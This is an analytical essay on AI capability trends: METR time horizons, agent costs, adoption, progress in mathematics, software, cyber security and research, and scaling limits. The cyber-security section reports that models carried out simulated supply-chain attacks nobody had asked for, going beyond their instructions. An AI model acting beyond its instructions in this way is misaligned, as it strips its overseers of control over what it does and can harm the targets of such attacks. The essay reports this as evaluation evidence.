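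The misfit matters most at high success rates. For Opus 4.5, Ord's rule gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while extending METR's fitted curve to 99% gives about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. METR's flatter curve also makes the threshold much less sharp. With Opus 4.5's slope, going from 10% to 90% success on the 40-hour project takes nearly eleven doublings of the time horizon, or more than three years. Under Ord's rule, it takes four and a half doublings, or sixteen months.

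### Why success falls more slowly than the rule predicts

One explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a formula that allows for this,

$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$,

in which the failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls during the task if *k* is smaller. Every model came out below 1. Hamilton compares agents with large animals, which have far more cells than small ones that could turn cancerous but don't get correspondingly more cancer, probably because they evolved better ways of correcting errors.

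Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the constant hazard rate. He estimates *k* at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its 80% horizon is unusually short relative to its 50% horizon. A lower *k* would explain this, but its fitted *k* was about the same as other agents'. He also found that Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's does, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

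The same flat curve can arise even if the failure rate doesn't change. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes. An agent completes 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks, because it fails nearly all the hard ones at either length. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent rarely fails in its second hour.

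*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations, and suggests using repeated attempts instead. If the failure rate is constant throughout each task, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as to complete a comparable two-hour task once (44% in the example). If agents grow steadier as they work, they should complete the two-hour task more often than they succeed in both one-hour attempts.

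Zhao found no model for which METR's repeated runs showed a falling failure rate. For the five best models in METR's older data, the runs suggested a rising rate, as would happen if mistakes accumulated. In the newer data, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when the analysis used only tasks with measured human times. The test also assumes that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length, which nobody has verified, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Zhao's analysis is a good reason to doubt that failure rates fall, but rather weak evidence that they rise.

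METR gives more direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take a person between one and a half and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. As the time horizon rises smoothly, a model may therefore go quite suddenly from always failing a given task to always succeeding at it, with the change coming on different dates for different tasks. Someone with one task to hand over may see a sudden change, while a company with thousands of tasks sees a gradual rise.

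### Jobs with a part that only people can do

Most jobs combine several kinds of work, and the slowest part limits the whole. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast as a person, and people do the rest at their old speed, the job speeds up by a factor of

$\dfrac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program. For a job that takes a person 100 hours, with AI working a hundred times as fast, the law gives the following results.

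| Share of the work AI does | Hours the job now takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 times |
| 80% | 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 2 | 50 times |
| 100% | 1 | 100 times |

Raising the share of automated work from 80% to 90% adds a little over four to the speed-up factor, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds about ninety-one. If the share rose by ten points a year, a forecaster would see modest effects for most of a decade and then a much larger one in the last year.

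OpenAI's success rates suggest how early in that process AI research may be. Imagine a project divided equally between monitoring training runs (79% success), launching them (35%) and writing code to run finished models (25%). If agents' successful attempts took no time and people redid the failed ones, the project would go about 1.9 times as fast. Raising the success rate for monitoring to 100% would increase that to only 2.1 times, while raising the other two rates to 79% would increase it to 4.8 times.

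Checking the AI's work lowers all of these figures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can need a lot of human correction. If checking took a tenth of the original working time, the first speed-up would fall from 1.9 to 1.6.

The formula treats the job as fixed, but people reorganise jobs when parts of them become easier. A laboratory that lacks good judgement about which idea to test may test twenty ideas instead of one. It then needs less judgement per result, though it pays for more computing. A lack of judgement may therefore hold the laboratory back less even before AI learns that skill, which would make the final jump smaller than the table implies. The jump will happen only if AI learns the last part of the job.

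### When the machine becomes cheaper

A company can let an agent try a task first, have someone check the result, and give the task to a person if the agent failed. Suppose that the attempt costs *c*, checking costs *v*, a person's work costs *w*, and the agent succeeds with probability *p*. Trying the agent first saves money if

$c + v + (1-p)w < w$, or more simply $c + v < pw$.

An eight-hour task costs $1,200 (*w*) when done by someone who costs $150 an hour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the best models do tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, which is $36 here. If checking takes five hours, it costs $750, bringing the total to $786. At a 50% success rate, the agent saves $600 of human work on average, so the company is better off without it. Even a free agent wouldn't be worth using at that rate, because checking alone costs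 more than $600. At 70%, the agent saves $840 on average, and a cost-conscious company would start using it for every such task.

Agents may not stay this cheap. Ord has pointed out that if the cost of running the best agents grows faster than their horizons, those agents will become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen. Redwood Research finds no such trend so far.

In July 2026 METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the effort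 behind each record. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% of extra speed.

METR then gave several models up to $10,000 each to try to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort in the whole project. Most of the human cost estimate is guesswork, and The Decoder notes that METR tested no model as recent as Claude Opus 5. The agents also worked alone, so the study doesn't measure how much they would help a person who decides when to use them.

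Those results agree with a pattern that *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) had described that spring. Agents can generally do a task for less than a person would charge, or can't do it at all, so spending more on an agent soon stops helping. If this continues, agents will be cheaper than people at most tasks as soon as they can do them, unless checking the work is expensive.

### Running many copies

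When a model learns a rare skill, its developer can run as many copies as it has chips for, whereas a person who learns the skill adds only one expert. Suppose a country has 200 specialists who can audit the software in medical devices. Each audit takes 40 hours, so together they do 10,000 a year. A model that can almost do an audit adds nothing to that total. If the next version can do one in an hour on a single chip, a thousand chips can match the specialists' yearly output in ten hours, even though the improvement between versions may be no larger than usual.

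If the law then requires a specialist to spend an hour reviewing each audit, the total rises only 40-fold, to 400,000. That is still a large change, but the specialists' available hours now limit the number of audits.

Running more copies of an AI system also can't replace the ability to do long tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different workers could solve them at the same time. Debugging a complex system can't be divided this way, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

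Copies of an agent also share the same weaknesses, so running more of them doesn't help with tasks the agent never solves. If an agent always solves a third of tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest, ten attempts at every task raise its success rate from 50% to just under 67%. More attempts would add almost nothing, and someone still has to recognise the right answer among them.

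OpenAI's researchers already work with copies on a small scale. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. Daily agent work per researcher had grown from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days.

### The objection from slow adoption

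Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have long criticised exaggerated claims about AI, deny that society will change abruptly when AI crosses a threshold in capability. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and adopting those products. Adoption is the slowest because people, organisations and laws have to change. Their main precedent is electricity, which took about forty years to clearly raise productivity because factories gained little until owners rebuilt them around electric motors. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

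The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* made a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview, arguing that a record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade American companies to give up control.

Even if every manager is perfectly rational, the cost formula implies that companies should adopt agents at different times. A company whose checking costs 20% of the human price should start using agents at a success rate of 23%, while one whose checking costs 80% should wait for 83%. If the success curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's, the horizon must double about seven times to get from the first threshold to the second. That would take two years at the recent pace or four at the older one, not counting the time needed to rewrite contracts and retrain workers. With thousands of separate thresholds across an economy, total adoption would rise gradually.

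Some effects don't need wide adoption. A single mathematician with a model can publish a proof, and one criminal group can attack thousands of companies that have never used AI. The companies that build the models are also the first to use them. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. OpenAI also asked staff, hypothetically, what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

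Electric motors are also an imperfect precedent. Factory owners had to buy them and rebuild their factories around them, while a company that already uses an AI service can get a better model overnight. An agent that could take over a remote worker's accounts and instructions would require even less reorganisation. But someone would still have to take responsibility for the agent's mistakes, and that need is a large part of what slows adoption in medicine and law.

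Even rapid adoption doesn't guarantee results. TechRadar notes that OpenAI's records of rising research activity don't independently establish faster scientific progress. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore probably right about national productivity and hospitals, where three to five years is a short time. Their argument is much weaker for effects that one laboratory, company or attacker can cause alone, because crossing a capability threshold could then have consequences within weeks.

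## Did progress from 2023 to 2026 bring differences in kind?

GPT-6 Astra scores 41 ECI points higher than GPT-4, a gain about as large as the one in the three-year forecast, so looking back at it is one way to judge that forecast. Forecasters have some reason to expect more differences in kind by 2029 if the past gain brought them, but they need other support for that claim if it brought only higher scores.

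Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) ask in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubt that benchmark curves can settle it. They are probably right, because a point on the ECI doesn't show what an older model could have done with more money. Individual pieces of work are more informative, and one can apply the five tests to them with GPT-4 as the earlier system.

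The mechanism test is inconclusive in every field. Developers have changed how they train models since 2023, and the models now write out many intermediate steps, but this doesn't establish that a network solves a given problem by a different internal process. Users' impressions are weak evidence too. One user quoted in thezvi's *AI #196* thought that Google's Gemini Neon "simply thinks about problems differently", which could mean a new process or just a new style.

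### Mathematics

*We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, an article about OpenAI's o3, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's late-2024 prediction about the hardest problems in FrontierMath: "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least." Less than two years later, models had saturated even the harder Tier 4.

A model can sometimes reach the correct answer to a FrontierMath problem by faulty reasoning, but a proof is valid only if every step holds. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that results without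 such a proof could contain errors.

thezvi reports a bigger claim from November, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, with deep consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. thezvi also reports that Anthropic proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, and says the series of results astonished the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

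If Lean accepts the file, a gap in the reasoning is very unlikely. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, or whether the file assumes something it should have proved. Specialists have to read the definitions and assumptions to check that, which is much less work than reading the proof. The report comes from thezvi, who is a commentator and not a mathematician, so the Riemann proof remains a claim until specialists who had no part in the work confirm it.

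Who planned the proof also matters. If Alpöge did and Claude filled in the details, Claude was a very capable assistant, but if Claude found the plan, it did something much closer to what a leading mathematician does.

In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender argue that the mathematical results of summer 2026 proved less novel than they had seemed once experts examined them. This is plausible, since a model trained on most of the literature may reassemble an argument that few people remember. The objection is harder to apply to a problem that has been open for more than 160 years, if the proof holds. In December Zvi described a similar dispute about an OpenAI paper that may have built new theory as well as solving an existing problem. Critics say the paper failed to cite relevant earlier work, which would make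 its theory less original.

The ability test is whether GPT-4 could have done any of this with a thousand times the budget. Lean catches each mistake as it comes, so even a weak model could retry a line until it passed. Without retries, a model that gets each line right 99.9% of the time would have about a one in 10³³ chance of writing 76,000 correct lines in a row, and a thousand times as many attempts would make no practical difference. But retrying doesn't help with choosing a route through a long proof, because Lean accepts a true but useless intermediate result as readily as a useful one. GPT-4 probably lacked the skill to choose a route, and if so the difference is one of ability. Running GPT-4 on the easier OpenAI results with a very large budget would be a better test than this arithmetic.

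The results fit the unpredictability sense less well. Steinhardt's 2023 forecast for 2030 included this kind of theorem-proving, though his date seems to have been too late.

### Software

The rise in the 50% time horizon from about four minutes to about forty hours doesn't settle whether the difference is one in kind, because nobody knows how often GPT-4 would have completed a forty-hour task. If its failure rate had been constant throughout the task, as in Ord's original rule, the chance would be one in 2⁶⁰⁰, and no feasible number of attempts would have helped. On a curve as flat as the one METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5, the chance would be about 2.4%, so a hundred attempts would probably include a success. Both figures extrapolate far beyond anything METR measured for GPT-4. The estimate for a hundred attempts also assumes that they are independent, although agents tend to fail repeatedly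 at the same tasks.

A change of role is easier to see. thezvi reports that Eli Tyre spent 70 hours of screen time over two months building software with a Claude subscription. At Tyre's request, Claude Fable estimated that the same software would previously have taken at least 7,000 hours and $500,000. That estimate is less trustworthy because it comes from the same family of models that did the work. But even if it is ten times too high, Tyre got ten times as much done per hour as he would have without AI, and he is very unlikely to have inspected every line.

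The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, took 11 days. Porting means rewriting a working program in another language or for another kind of machine. It suits AI agents unusually well because they can compare the new program with the old one at every stage. The Bun port is good evidence that AI can help finish a large project quickly when the goal is exact, but weaker evidence about software whose purpose is still undecided. How far it counts as a change of role also depends on how closely engineers directed the work.

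Researchers at OpenAI evidently value their agents highly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a survey in which their median offer for keeping the agents was 30% of their team's computing power or, alternatively, 40% of its people. The choice was hypothetical, so these figures are uncertain, but it is hard to imagine a research team offering anything like that for GPT-4.

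Software progress is a weak example of a difference in kind by the unpredictability test. Cotra wrote in March 2026 that January's forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative", but the time horizon reported in November was only at about the forecast's 80th percentile. The forecaster had therefore put about a one-in-five chance on a time horizon at least that long, so the result was not unforeseen.

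### Cyber security

Earlier models could complete parts of a simulated attack on a computer network, and the best models can now complete a whole one. An attacker who gets only halfway may gain nothing, so the improvement that let models finish the attack matters more than an earlier improvement of the same size.

The most recent figures come from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a simulated attack through a target's software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between these two models is one of degree. If Sol's runs are independent, it would succeed at least once in six runs about 32% of the time, slightly more often than Astra succeeds in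 one. Nobody had asked either model to make this attack, so the rates also depend on how often each one goes beyond its instructions. A difference in kind from GPT-4's abilities is much more plausible, but this comparison doesn't include GPT-4.

Effects outside the laboratory are harder to classify. Gebru and Bender argue that the summer's hacking incidents were basically failures of ordinary security, and breaking into a badly protected system isn't a new kind of achievement. In December, though, Zvi reported that American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cyber security. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Zvi treated this as a case of AI gaining abilities that people had not considered, but he was still waiting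 for more clarity. If he is right, this may become the best example so far of an unforeseen ability. For it to meet the effects test as well, someone would have to show that a forecaster had named such an outcome beforehand.

### Research judgement

Lean can check a proof and a test suite can check a program, but no such tool can check a decision about what is worth doing. METR's November update included judgement tasks meant to measure this kind of work. Kinniment and colleagues had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. They also had models design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. A good design has to measure something that matters and be hard to cheat, and a program can't easily score either quality.

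According to press accounts, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible because METR's researchers could rate a design as passable without wanting to use it. The finding about usefulness may also cover older models, while the higher rating applies to the newest. Together, the findings are evidence that the designs improved over the year, but not yet enough to produce any that the staff wanted.

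The staff's verdict matters more for the role test, because a manager can't hand over the design of evaluations to a system whose designs nobody uses. But the ratings make it risky to call the weakness permanent. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish, so a forecaster can't simply extend the year's improvement to predict when models will overcome the weakness. Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

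Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a whole project. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be especially critical of work on their own subject. Still, the split between finished engineering and unacceptable research matches what METR found.

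The results of METR's experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun are more mixed. The Decoder reports that the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He found many of them unoriginal but praised one clever low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. The experiment also compared models on equal budgets, which is rare. GPT-5.5 made a small gain and GPT-5 made none, which is weak evidence of a difference in ability, though a full test would have given GPT-5 far more money than GPT-5.5.

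OpenAI staff told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still came mainly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. But some pretraining specialists had worked out solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that it had suggested important ideas. Another claimed to be better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

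This is some way beyond GPT-4's role in 2023 but short of independence. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It added that people still set the priorities. This fits rather well with Franco and colleagues' argument that as AI systems learn more, the human contribution moves, mostly to places that existing measures don't record. Anthropic redacted what Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the most important evidence from METR's study, which makes it harder to establish whether AI has changed the pace of research.

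### Uneven success at real work

In November, OpenAI published success rates for agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The average rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, but rates varied widely by type of work. They were 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions, 29% for building environments in which to train or test models, and 25% for the code that runs finished models. For broader categories of work, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

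These differences don't simply follow what people find difficult. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "jagged" to describe models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A model could therefore differ from GPT-4 in kind at proving theorems but only in degree at keeping a diary, so a single verdict on "AI" would be wrong about one of those tasks.

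Keeping a diary is one of the tasks AI agents do badly. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test of personal tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and fraudulent messages. The test draws on more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, and agents attempted each task three times. GPT-6 Astra did best, but it succeeded on all three attempts in fewer than half of the tasks. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school 79.5% of the time. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases.

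The software around the models accounts for some of this. One Meta model succeeded 56% of the time in one software environment and 38.1% in another, and the researchers did not test the companies' own consumer products. But if people have to check whether an agent has left something like the school run off their calendar, they have not really delegated the job of managing it.

### Hours on benchmarks, minutes at work

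Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the broadest case that benchmarks exaggerate what has changed. He gives 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The models' ECI scores imply horizons of roughly nine and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer. He puts the overestimate in the original *AI 2027* scenario at more than 100 times.

His explanation is that evaluators need tasks a program can score, which selects for tidy work. METR had acknowledged much of this, and Transformer repeats its list of differences from real jobs, including that the tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish a single mistake. Training probably widens the gap between benchmark results and performance in real jobs. Any task that a program can score can be used for reinforcement learning, so models get the most practice at work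 that resembles the benchmarks.

Naam's OpenAI figure already allows for employees giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, which no worker could complete. He finds that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions.

A better reply is that METR's times come from people who are new to the code. If someone who knows it well needs a tenth as long, the OpenAI gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to a little over three. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also finds that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error had inflated the horizons, the gap would shrink further, to about 1.4. But this assumes that both corrections are large and that both shrink the gap. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed human attempts, METR's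 horizons rose by 28 to 47%, which would widen the gap.

Using an 80% success rate also makes the gap look larger. At 50%, the time horizon is about 40 hours on METR's tasks and 2.2 hours on OpenAI's, a factor of 18. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took up to about 18 times as long as regular maintainers. Unfamiliarity with the code could therefore explain most of the gap at this success rate, although the two horizons may belong to different models, so the match could be partly luck.

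Naam's other claim, that the gap is growing, matters more for forecasts. It rests on the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon. OpenAI's 50% horizon has doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. Agents seem to be getting better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones. This could reflect a lasting weakness or a change in the work staff delegate.

If the gap is a constant 18-fold, GPT-4's horizon on real research tasks would be about 13 seconds instead of four minutes, but the growth since GPT-4 would be the same. ErnestScribbler finds that METR's doubling times change by less than 10% in every variation tried, which supports the growth rate on METR's own tasks. This doesn't show that real work followed the same trend, and OpenAI's monthly figures begin only in January 2026. Naam's figures count more against claims that AI's role has changed, because few people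 would hand a whole project to an agent that fails one in five 15-minute tasks.

The table gives a verdict for each field, with GPT-4 as the earlier system.

| Domain | Sense of "kind" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Ability | Probably yes; the case becomes very strong if specialists confirm the Riemann proof |
| Mathematics | Unpredictability | Partly; forecasters expected the ability, but later |
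| Software | Ability | Likely, but time horizons alone can't establish it |
| Software | Role | Yes for some projects with an exact goal; not for software work in general |
| Software | Unpredictability | No; the outcome was within recorded forecasts |
| Cyber security | Ability | Probably yes since GPT-4; a difference of degree between the latest models tested |
| Cyber security | Effects and unpredictability | Open; depends on what lies behind the cryptography warnings |
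| AI research | Role | Partly; agents do well-defined tasks while people choose the direction |
| AI research | Effects | Open; the most important evidence is not public |
| Research judgement | Ability | Not shown; ratings have improved, but METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful |
| Everyday personal tasks | Role | No; people still have to check the results |
| All domains | Mechanism | Unknown |

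## Can the inputs behind the trend keep growing?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra, AI companies multiplied the computing power, data and money behind their models many times over. Another capability gain as large as the one between those models would probably require these inputs to keep multiplying through 2029, because a given amount of extra compute improves a large model much less than a small one.

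### What the scaling law requires

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and described the pretraining loss as

$L(N,D) = E + \dfrac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \dfrac{B}{D^{\beta}}$,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would still have. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited text it has seen. Developers can shrink only these two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

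Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model has to learn from less text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. At the time, most developers were enlarging their models but leaving the text at around 300 billion tokens. To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points above Gopher.

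The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a chart and found that the formula with the published constants fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and DeepMind had also rounded the constants it printed.

| Fit | *E* | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
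| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

With the corrected exponents, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for 29 times as much text, down from 43 times with the original ones. The corrected floor is also higher, so there is less error left to remove. Chinchilla's own reducible loss falls from 0.23 to 0.16.

If a developer divides the budget well, the reducible loss is proportional to

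$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$,

which is $C^{-0.178}$ with the corrected exponents. Ten times the compute therefore leaves about 66% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, the formula gives these values.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 1.886 |
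| 1,000 | 0.046 | 1.863 |

In each row, compute is ten times higher than in the row before, and the reducible loss is about a third lower. The reducible loss can therefore fall at a steady rate only while compute grows exponentially. It falls by about 22% a year if compute quadruples every year, and by 7% a year if compute grows by 50% every year.

The formula is only a fit to past models, and a different formula can fit them as well or better. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a variant that cut the error on the most distant predictions to about a sixth in one test but hardly improved them in another. Hobbs and colleagues write that theory partly explains why scaling laws hold but doesn't guarantee that more scale will keep bringing useful gains.

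### Compute, chips, money and electricity

Training compute for frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this rate still holds for the newest models, but the total supply of AI computing is easier to estimate. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says this supply has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, or about fivefold a year.

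Much of that growth used resources that already existed. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to chips for AI. Huge amounts of text were already digitized. Second Thoughts expects some of these advantages to run out, and the industry can't convert its video-game capacity to AI a second time.

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. All four estimates had wide ranges.

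| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in moving data within and between chips | 3 × 10³¹ |

If training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and training compute grows fourfold each year from its release, it reaches the electricity limit in late 2029. Electricity was the tightest constraint in this analysis, but growth would reach the chip limit only about a year later. For chips, Epoch was mainly worried about advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and about the supply of fast memory.

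Todd reached a similar date in early 2025 by looking at one input at a time. He thought that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many but would struggle to produce fifty times as many. He estimated that total AI compute was growing threefold a year and that the best chips were improving by 35% a year, which implies that the number of chips grows about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the industry would need five times as many chips by early 2027 and fifty times as many by about the start of 2030.

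Todd calculated that if chip sales stayed at the level they were at when he wrote, AI chips would use over 4% of American electricity by 2028. Ten times as many chips would use over 40%, which he thought possible only with many new power plants. Epoch AI has found that the power needed for the largest training runs doubles about every year. If AI's total electricity use also doubled every year, it would go from 4% to 40% in a little over three years.

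Funding may keep growing for about as long. Todd expected a model trained with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute to cost around $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay out of their profits. The next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions, comparable to the Apollo programme, and the one after that would require trillions. By 2026, developing a leading model cost several billion dollars, and Second Thoughts counts only five companies that had been able to spend that much. Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a $3 billion cost would pass $100 billion in about four years.

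Revenue could raise that limit. In 2025 the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew nearly fivefold, to $30.4 billion, which gave investors more reason to fund the next step than Todd could assume when he wrote. But revenue can't grow fivefold a year for long either, because four more years at that rate would bring it to $19 trillion, more than half of American GDP.

### Text and better algorithms

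The amount of text used to train frontier models has grown 2.6-fold a year, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Epoch AI has estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers will run out of it between 2026 and 2032. Developers may be close already, since *The sample efficiency black hole* puts current training sets at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

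The corrected scaling law offers a rough check on this date. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, so 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training that model would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. If compute keeps quadrupling from GPT-4's level, frontier runs would reach that amount in 2028.

A developer can train on the same text several times, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that repeated tokens add less and less. Images, video and model-written text could also add to the supply of training data. Epoch's limit for 2030 is much higher than the text-only figure, largely because it counts other kinds of data. I therefore expect limited data to make progress more expensive before it stops progress.

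Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher on the same compute budget only because DeepMind divided it differently between model size and training data. By the corrected formula, this change helped about as much as doubling the compute would have. Todd put the total efficiency gain at threefold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates about 3.5-fold.

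These gains require researchers and compute for experiments, and companies need more of both as each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and Todd expected the supply of talented people to become a problem in the early 2030s. Because experiments also use chips, a chip shortage would both limit the size of models and delay the discovery of better ways to train them.

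| Input | Recent growth per year | Nearest limit | When it may bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than fourfold | Electricity and chips | About 2030 |
| Money | 2.4-fold for the largest runs | Company profits and revenue | About 2030 |
| Chips | About 2.2-fold in number | Leading factories, packaging and memory | 2027 to 2030 |
| Electricity | About twofold for the largest runs | New power plants | 2028 to 2031 |
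| Text | 2.6-fold | About 300 trillion public tokens | 2026 to 2032 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 to 3.5-fold | Researchers and compute for experiments | Early 2030s |

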